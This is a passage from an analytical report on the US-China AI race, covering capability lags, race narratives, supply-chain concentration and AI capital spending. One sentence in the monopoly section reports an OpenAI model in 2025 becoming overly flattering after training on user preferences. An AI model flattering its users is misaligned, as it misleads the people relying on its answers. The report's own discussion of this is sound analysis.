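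The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by April 2026. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of two months. An American agency might prefer results that show America ahead, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the scores and kept some of them private so that developers could not prepare for them.

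The lag is clearest in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a July test in which British and American government testers had K3 carry out a simulated attack on a company network. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another 41 tests, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while those models did so in 20 on average. The gap in hacking has narrowed, however. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports UK AISI's estimate that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

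Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. The 2026 evidence therefore fits a lag of roughly four to eight months on broad tests better than one of "weeks" or "years".

### Why 3 percent and six months can both be right

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the AI gap between the United States and China at about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026. Its earlier estimates were 15 percent at the start of the year and 9 percent in May, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The same two models can be both 3 percent and six months apart, although only the first gap sounds like a tie.

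CAISI's method shows why. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where e is about 2.718. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), then equal e^(θ − δ), so a fixed advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI's published scale stretches these abilities so that every 200 points triple the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. How large that looks in percentage points depends on the difficulty of the task:

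| Task | Weaker model solves | Stronger model solves | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 58% | 48 |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 |
| Easy | 90% | 99% | 9 |
| Very easy | 97% | 99.8% | 3 |

The real scores followed this pattern. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 97%. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 78% and 44%. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model about as able as DeepSeek's and found GPT-5, which was released about eight months before it. An average over mostly easy tests could therefore show a gap of 3 percent between models eight months apart in ability.

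The gap between American and Chinese models' test scores shrinks as both approach full marks, even if the lag in months stays the same, and it can widen again when testers move to harder questions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reported that the gap had fallen from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, but Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 15 percent at the start of 2026. The two figures probably differ because they come from different tests, since nothing else suggests that China fell far behind in between.

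Even with a lag of five months, China could take longer than that to match today's best American model. scaling01 extended the trends and estimated that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it in April 2026. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so comparing public models probably understates the gap.

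### Compute, everyday use and borrowed progress

The countries are much further apart in compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵, some 33 times fewer, to train Qwen3-Max, released two months later. Epoch AI marks both figures as speculative. The two models nevertheless scored 147 and 145 on its index, a difference within the margin of error. Alibaba may have used its compute more efficiently, or learned from models that others had built. But extra compute also lets a company run more copies of a finished model, an advantage that benchmark scores do not measure.

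Chinese models do well in everyday use. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most popular model in the month to early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Price partly explains this, and OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The evidence on use in industry is mostly expert opinion. William Matthews of the British think tank Chatham House considers China well placed to spread new technology at scale, according to the think tank's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025). If he is right, China could gain more economically from slightly weaker models than the United States does from the best ones.

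Limits on chips may now be widening China's lag in capability. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major models, expects this to become a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but did not. One source partly attributed this to better American defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Both the longer wait between Moonshot's models and the nine-month lag are forecasts, and Z.ai did release a smaller model in November, which it says performs like models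 about three times the size.

A developer that trains its models on the leader's output, a practice called distillation, can follow closely without being able to take the lead. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using the output of American models to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, as Amodei proposes. They therefore separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets through distillation, smuggled chips or spying. Chinese progress would also slow to the extent that it depends on American models.

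### Whether China is trying to reach AGI first

One argument that China is not racing to AGI rests on the government's published plans. Its most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to use AI throughout industry to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the government says only that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body compares AI with the steam engine and electricity, technologies that enrich a country through wide use and give little reward for having them first.

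The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's compute under central control, which Transformer regards as necessary for a serious state project. This inaction is stronger evidence than the government's plans. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States shows the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Some of China's most prominent scientists also doubt that ever larger language models lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, argues that true AGI would have to interact with the physical world.

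People who think China is racing can reply that the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). Moonshot built a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Z.ai designed one with about 3 trillion, even though chips are scarce. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and its leaders still call for faster development. The government could let companies compete and step in once one of them came close to AGI. It would also leave any secret project out of its published plans.

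Low spending by Chinese AI companies is ambiguous evidence about whether they are racing. Transformer points out that Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Z.ai is a start-up, and a company as large as Alibaba can fund research from its other businesses. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that staking everything on compute would make no sense for Chinese developers, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, they may be holding back because they lack the means, and might stop if chips became plentiful.

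By the same test, the evidence for the United States is mixed. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Yet Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and in its 2025 AI Action Plan the administration seeks "global dominance" largely by getting other countries to use American technology. The evidence that companies in both countries are pursuing AGI is much stronger than the evidence that either government is.

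### What the two governments do about each other

A government can act out of fear of a race even if it has no plan to win one. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. After ChatGPT came out the following month, three ideas gained influence in Washington: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever got it first would dominate for good. By the end of Biden's term, officials said nearly every decision on AI was meant to keep China from winning.

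The Trump administration has been less consistent. David Sacks argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips, because a ban would push China to develop its own. The administration let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, ship its powerful H200 to China under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not always acted as if it were in a race. But a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Chinese developers had rented such chips to avoid the ban on importing them.

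Whether the controls work is disputed. Phenomenal World (2025) thinks the Biden-era limits may well have pushed Chinese companies to innovate instead of holding them back. The delays that Moonshot expects suggest that the controls do slow development. Both effects are possible, because a chip shortage can delay the next model while pushing engineers to find more efficient methods that help them for years.

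China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and large clusters of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Companies would face restrictions on installing certain models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. China would probably have drafted stricter controls if it believed it was close to a decisive secret, though it can add to the list later.

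Chinese officials regard American AI as a threat, but the danger they describe is more immediate than AGI. According to ABC News, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system. He named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

Earlier in 2026, the two governments were also considering official talks about AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. As of mid-September, Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump in Washington later that month. China published its draft controls in October and the American rule on data centres followed in November, so any understanding between the two leaders did not stop either side from tightening its restrictions.

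In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, Rhodium Group, which analyses the Chinese economy, describes a "snowball effect" in which the United States tries harder to hold back Chinese AI and China looks for leverage in return, possibly over Taiwan. Each government can then cite the other's latest move as proof that it was right to worry.

### How the race story spread, and who gained

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim traced the history of the idea that the United States and China are racing in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study of technology companies' influence on US-China relations. One of the four summarised it in Transformer, an AI policy publication that another of them edits. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also supports the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. The article discloses this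 funding and names the foundation as a funder of two research organisations that helped to shape Biden's policy, so its criticism extends to Transformer's main funder.

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when the Chinese government published its AI goal for 2030. That year Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

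Military suppliers made a similar case. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million that year to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, had both urged Washington to spend more to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. This sequence is consistent with the warnings having increased spending, but it does not show how much the Pentagon would have spent without them.

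The idea of a race then became an argument against regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration policy proposals that mentioned China more than 30 times, even in its case for training AI on copyrighted work. Companies also began funding super PACs that campaign for candidates friendly to AI. Rendall and colleagues record that Trump expressed the idea as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

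Companies that agree there is a race want opposite policies on chips. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on them, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which wants to sell those chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The AI Now Institute, in *AI Arms Race 2.0*, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them government support. Claims that China is catching up can also help Chinese companies, which want foreign customers to trust their models.

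Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that even if the race is real, it is a poor reason to avoid regulation. He says the case against rules depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that going faster without safeguards makes a country safer. Because rivals catch up within months, he says, a country that scraps its rules gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion challenges Abiri's first objection, but the other two do not depend on how long a lead lasts.

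People who benefit from promoting the idea of a race may still be right about it. Aschenbrenner's investment fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres, but he would presumably have made the same investments if he sincerely believed his thesis. An interest like his is a good reason to look for evidence from people who do not share it. That evidence supports the claim that Chinese models are close behind, but gives much less support to the claim that the Chinese government is trying to win a race to AGI.

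Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the strongest case against that second claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating on purpose. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain overstated a foreign threat. But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh also finds it plausible that AI could one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He therefore disagrees with Aschenbrenner more about China's intentions than about what a lead could be worth.

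### How a false belief could start a race

Suppose each government would most like both to hold back, but would rather race than hold back alone. The table gives invented values for the United States, and China's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability American officials assign to China racing. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p, so holding back is better only if p is below one half. If the officials put p at 20%, they hold back. If lobbyists persuade them that it is 60%, they race, even if China had no intention of racing. China sees this, makes the same calculation and races too. The officials' false belief has then become true, so later events will not reveal their mistake.

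The result depends on the value assigned to racing while the other country holds back. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world might raise that value from 2 to 4, and then the United States should race whatever it believes about China. Correcting false beliefs about China can prevent a race only if both governments prefer shared restraint to victory, which is close to what Tristan Harris hopes they will come to believe.

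Some signs suggest that talk of a race is making restraint harder. The AI Action Plan, released in July 2025 just before a large AI conference in Shanghai, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy who attended the conference, reported that a Chinese participant said this opening made things very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. In Washington, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 for discussing international regulation on a panel with two Chinese scientists. These are anecdotes about the mood in each capital. As of spring 2026, the Chinese government had not pooled the country's compute in a single project, which is the step that would most clearly show it had joined a race.

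## How chips, data centres and models came into few hands

A race to build the most capable AI excludes everyone who cannot afford the chips. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao argues that this barrier arose because OpenAI and its rivals chose to pursue AGI by building ever larger models. In her account, success then depended on money, chips, data, land, energy and cheap labour, so only a handful of very large companies could compete.

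### Karen Hao's argument in *Empire of AI*

Hao's main example is OpenAI. According to de Haro's *How AI Companies Became Empires*, it began as a nonprofit partly because it could not outbid Google for researchers and hoped to attract them with a mission. Once it had the researchers, it needed supercomputers, so it set up a for-profit arm and raised billions from Microsoft and others. The AI Now Institute (2025) traces the pattern back to about 2012, when researchers realised that existing methods worked much better with more data and computing power. The big technology companies already had both and hired the people who knew how to use them.

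In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao says she calls AI companies empires because of their size and influence and because they gain power by dispossessing most of the world. She also compares faith in AGI to the ideology that justified colonialism.

Much of Hao's evidence comes from people at the bottom of the industry. In Kenya she met workers who helped build a filter for OpenAI's models by reading some of the worst material online and equally disturbing text written by OpenAI's own models. Many suffered the same psychological harm as social media moderators. Another worker, Winnie, rated answers for the platform Remotasks. She waited months for tasks, then worked 22 hours at a stretch. Hao also points to Sam Altman's wish for 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033, about 45 times New York City's average electricity use. Altman put the cost at around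 $10 trillion, and Hao doubts that he can raise the money.

Hao compares AI development to crossing a forest. The industry bulldozes straight through and insists there is no other way, although a winding path would also reach the far side. Her favourite example of the winding path is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and needed relatively few chips. AlphaFold shows that a small, specialised system can be very useful, but it came from one of the richest companies in the world, so smaller models do not necessarily mean more owners. It also cannot write software or answer a customer's letter, and Hao has less evidence that small models can match large ones at such general work.

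Reviewers mostly praised the reporting. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* called the book a "jaw-dropping indictment" but found its roadmap for change "a little rudimentary". Hao wants stricter transparency rules, protection for data workers and AI projects that communities run themselves, such as an effort in New Zealand to revive the Māori language.

Hao's book wrongly stated that a data centre Google had proposed near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the 88,000 residents of Cerrillos. Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, brought the mistake to her attention (WIRED, 2025). In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), Masley calculated that her numbers implied each resident used only 0.2 litres of water a day, less than a person needs to drink. A Chilean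 government document had labelled cubic metres as litres, which made the town's consumption look a thousand times smaller than it was. Hao's correction (2025) indicates that the data centre could use about as much water as the residents, since Google said the site could use 5.33 billion litres a year and the residents used 5.10 billion.

Hao and Masley still disagree about that comparison. Google's figure was the most water it would be allowed to draw, and Masley notes that a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used only about a fifth of its limit. Hao answers that nobody agrees on how far to reduce the permitted maximum when estimating actual use, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. She also corrected a global estimate of 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons a year by 2027. That figure measured the water AI would withdraw from its source, and only about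 a tenth of it would evaporate. These corrections weaken her case that data centres deprive poor communities of water, but not her claim about competition, which depends on what the largest models cost.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share, which makes large shares count for much more than small ones, and add the results. If one company has 90% of a market and another has 10%, the index is 90² + 10² = 8,100 + 100 = 8,200. Five equal companies give 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a single company gives 100² = 10,000.

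Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score. An index of 2,000 is equivalent to five equal companies, and 8,200 to about 1.2, so the small competitor adds little to the count. American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole AI supply chain, using figures as of July 2026. Earlier researchers had measured chips, clouds and minerals in different units, which prevented direct comparison. Akimitsu took published shares for each stage and rated their reliability, from official counts to rough substitutes. Where a source grouped small suppliers together, he left them out of the sum of squares, so his scores are minimum values.

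### From lithography machines to chatbots

The AI supply chain starts with machines that print circuits on silicon. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Nvidia designs most AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, but has no factories to make them. It relies on TSMC in Taiwan, the largest of the foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins a processor to stacks of very fast memory. Cloud companies put the finished chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use it to train models, which they sell directly or supply to other companies' applications.

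The table combines Akimitsu's figures with newer or more detailed ones from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) and Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. The foundry and memory shares are for the second quarter of 2026, and the cloud shares for the last quarter of 2025.

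| Stage | Main suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
| Chip-design software | Three companies, 74% together | 2,030 |
| AI accelerators | One company, about 86% | at least 7,400 |
| Chip making for other companies | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | about 5,350 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | about 3,900 |
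| Cloud computing | Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% | about 1,400 |
| Models, by use on OpenRouter | Largest provider 19% | about 1,150 |

Akimitsu does not name the company with 86% of accelerators, but it is almost certainly Nvidia. For applications, the best-known figure is ChatGPT's weekly users, of whom there were more than 900 million in February 2026. This is not a measure of market share, and many of those users probably use other chatbots too.

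Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, from the models that most of the public debate is about towards the physical inputs. For the minerals upstream of the chips, he measures concentration by country. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need, which gives a concentration index of 9,804. It also refines 79% of the world's cobalt and processes 93% of its graphite.

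The pattern is real, but the scores make it look more regular than it is. Akimitsu measures models and clouds by company but minerals by country, which makes them hard to compare. When he measures models by country, the index for 2026 rises to 5,539, because the United States and China build nearly all of them. That figure is based on only 23 models, but the two countries' shares of the 164 models in 2025 still give an index of about 4,000, more than twice the official threshold. Copper mining, at the far upstream end, scores only 1,206, about the same as models measured by company.

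The low score for models is the least reliable figure in the table. It comes only from OpenRouter, whose customers can easily switch between models, so a score based on all spending on AI models might well be higher.

Market shares also change. SK Hynix's share of the high-bandwidth memory market fell from 64% in mid-2025 to 50% a year later, which lowered the market's concentration index from about 4,760 to 3,900. In cloud computing, Google gained three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Amazon lost three (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, entered the world's top ten cloud providers for the first time.

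### If Taiwan's chip factories stopped

A production stage with one supplier is fragile because nobody else can step in. Akimitsu distinguishes the risk of paying more for an input from the risk of losing it altogether. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by about θ × 1%. If gallium makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost and its price rises tenfold, the chip costs only 0.9% more to make, but without gallium the factory cannot make it at all.

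China has already used this leverage, requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banning exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu reports a sharp price rise outside China, not a halt in chip making. Other countries could recover gallium from the ores they already process, which by one estimate would yield five times current world production. They would have to install the equipment first, and earlier producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production when cheaper Chinese gallium arrived.

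Taiwan is much harder to replace. Akimitsu gives it 92% of the world's most advanced logic chips, meaning processors rather than memory. But that figure comes from a 2021 report, and competitors have advanced since then. In early 2026 Intel and Samsung brought out chips made with 2-nanometre technology, the newest generation, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those were processors for laptops and phones, though, and replacing TSMC would also require matching its volume. Samsung's foundry took in $3.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with nearly $40.2 billion for TSMC. If Samsung had doubled its output, the increase would have replaced about 8% of TSMC's sales. TrendForce adds that AI demand had already filled TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre production lines, so the industry had little spare capacity.

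How long a stoppage would last depends on its cause:

- **An earthquake** might cost days or weeks. After a strong one in April 2024, TSMC said it had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours. A worse one could wreck buildings and machines.
- **A blockade or an export ban** would last as long as the politics behind it. The factories might survive intact, but a blockade would also cut off the chemicals and fuel they import.
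- **A war that destroyed the factories** would probably stop production for years, because TSMC or a competitor would have to build new ones, train staff and wait for machines from ASML.

Existing data centres would keep running in all three cases, so chatbots would stay online, but the supply of new accelerators would collapse. The computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a one-year stoppage could leave the largest training runs with a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have had. Developers could reduce this shortfall by moving chips from serving customers to training.

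Research on earlier disasters suggests that the damage would spread well beyond the chip makers. Akimitsu cites a 2016 study by the economists Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters at suppliers cause large losses for their customers, especially when the input is specialised and hard to replace. AI accelerators are extremely specialised and hard to replace.

A shortage would probably concentrate power further among companies. Those that already owned many accelerators could keep using them or rent them out at higher prices, while a start-up could not buy the chips it needed to compete. Among countries, a shortage might spread power more evenly. Export controls already limit China's access to TSMC's best chips, so a stoppage would take away more of America's new supply than of China's.

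### The case against an AI monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Railways were the classic example, because a second track beside the first would mostly duplicate its cost. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable AI models to tend towards natural monopoly, since the models are expensive to train and cheap to use. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues for early intervention. Measures under discussion include price and quality controls, public alternatives and support for new competitors.

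In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply that training costs little compared with the size of the market. They roughly assume that a leading model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for its users, and brings in more than $10 billion in revenue. One company serving everybody would spend $6 billion. Two companies that each trained a model and split the customers would spend $7 billion in total, about a sixth more. That still meets the formal definition of a natural monopoly, but the extra spending is small and the revenue easily covers it. The calculation leaves out the research that precedes a successful training run. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies were losing money, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth.

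Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that followers catch up quickly and cheaply. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib also cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months. Because performance improves slowly as compute grows, a company with far less compute than the leader can still build a model that is nearly as good.

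The halving of costs every eight months explains less than Goldstein and Salib suggest. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model six months later would still cost almost $600 million, which few companies could afford. Matching GPT-4 after 21 months would cost about $16 million, three times what DeepSeek reported for a better model. DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient, but its figure leaves out earlier research, as Goldstein and Salib concede. Chinese developers also learn from the output of American models, so they spend less partly because other companies have already paid to develop those models.

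Goldstein and Salib are more convincing when they argue that a large user base helps an AI developer less than it helps a social network. Each new member makes a social network more valuable to the rest, which helps the biggest network extend its lead. The most popular chatbot would have a similar advantage if chatbots improved mainly by learning from their users, but developers now make much of their progress with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This depends more on good problems than on many users. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became too flattering.

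Prices and rankings both point to competition. In August 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for GPT-5, an eighth of the $10 it had first charged for the less capable o3. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model at some point. Two start-ups overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when it had just invented the transformer. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* likewise finds that regulators have investigated for years without identifying lasting market power.

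The AI Now Institute looks at the same companies and sees much less change. Its 2025 list of key players consists of Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). Goldstein and Salib answer that none of these investors owns OpenAI or Anthropic outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. Both descriptions are accurate, since new companies did reach the top but needed the old ones' money and data centres to do it.

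### Whether competition among models spreads power

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis but acknowledge that both look more concentrated than models. They describe a future in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue by 2045 but compete so hard that they keep only 1% as profit. Most of the gains then go to the rest of society, unless a company elsewhere in the supply chain captures them.

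Suppose customers will pay $10 for a task, the chips for it cost $2 to make, and model developers have no other costs. If many developers compete but only one company sells chips, the developers bid against each other until they are paying nearly $10 for the chips, and the chip company keeps most of the $8 difference. If several chip companies compete as well, the prices of the chips and the task both fall towards $2, and customers keep most of the $8. Developers make little profit in either case, but customers benefit only if chip companies compete.

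Open-weight models mainly limit the power of model developers. Once a developer publishes a model, it cannot take back the copies or cut off a user it dislikes, and closed competitors can charge high prices only for what the free model cannot do. But users still need chips to run the model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes even if each is compressed to half a byte, which is several times the memory of a single accelerator. Most people and businesses will therefore rent computing from a cloud company. Users also depend on developers to keep publishing new models. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about two-thirds of activity on OpenRouter, so this limit on developers' power depends heavily on decisions made in China.

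Google, Microsoft and Amazon also have a conflict of interest, because they supply cloud computing to developers that they invest in or compete with. Any of them could favour its own models or refuse to serve a rival. Barnett (2026) considers this danger limited, because the large platforms compete with one another at every stage and with specialised companies at particular stages. He is probably right about clouds, since a developer that Microsoft turned away could go to Amazon, Google or a newer provider such as CoreWeave, all of which would want the business.

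Developers have fewer alternatives higher up the supply chain. A developer unhappy with Nvidia can use accelerators designed by Google, and AMD and Intel are trying to enter the market. But TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia, Google and AMD, using ASML's machines, so competition between those designers does little to protect a developer if TSMC stops production.

A company that can stop everyone else still has only a narrow form of power. ASML has a perfect score on the index, yet it cannot build a leading model or tell OpenAI what to do with one. It needs customers such as TSMC to stay in business and the Dutch government's permission to export its best machines. Akimitsu points out that American competition law cannot create a second ASML or break up another country's refineries, so governments fight over these stages with export controls and subsidies. Competition among model developers therefore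 protects customers from any one developer but does little to protect them from a government that controls a choke point.

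## How the AI build-out is paid for, and what would happen if it failed

Several companies can compete to build the best AI only while investors keep funding them, because AI companies buy chips and buildings years before customers' payments cover the cost. If investors stop, the companies with the most cash could buy the others.

### From investors to customers

The large cloud companies raise money from shareholders and lenders and add profits from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping. They spend it on chips and data centres, then rent the computing power to AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay partly from sales and partly with their own investors' money. The final customers are people who subscribe to chatbots and businesses that pay each time they use a model. In the long run, these customers' payments have to cover all of this spending.

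Adding up the revenue of every company in the AI supply chain exaggerates demand. If a subscriber pays OpenAI $20, OpenAI pays it to Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft pays it to Nvidia for chips, then the three companies together report $60 of revenue, although the customer spent only $20.

For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending (on long-lasting equipment and buildings), Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The four plans add up to as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon's total includes warehouses.

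Spending on this scale now exceeds the cash that even some very profitable companies bring in. In the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash and its capital spending was $51.4 billion, so its free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet still reported a profit of $26.2 billion, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is in use. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, to cover the shortfall. Meta's free cash flow also turned negative that quarter. Phillips (2026) points out in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, but that the boom now depends on investors' willingness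 to fund it.

The companies have promised far more than they have spent. By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Future leases made up $1.3 trillion and other orders $1.9 trillion. Alphabet's share was more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total is hard to compare with one year's spending because some leases run for 30 years and some of the money is for unrelated things such as content.

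Most of these promises do not appear as debt in the companies' accounts. 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese report on a Wall Street Journal analysis, explains how this works at Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana. Meta agreed to rent it for four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to 20, and promised to cover the bondholders' losses if it leaves early. Accounting rules keep the lease off Meta's balance sheet until the rent starts, and Meta records no liability for the guarantee because it considers payment unlikely. The arrangement is legal, and Meta discloses it.

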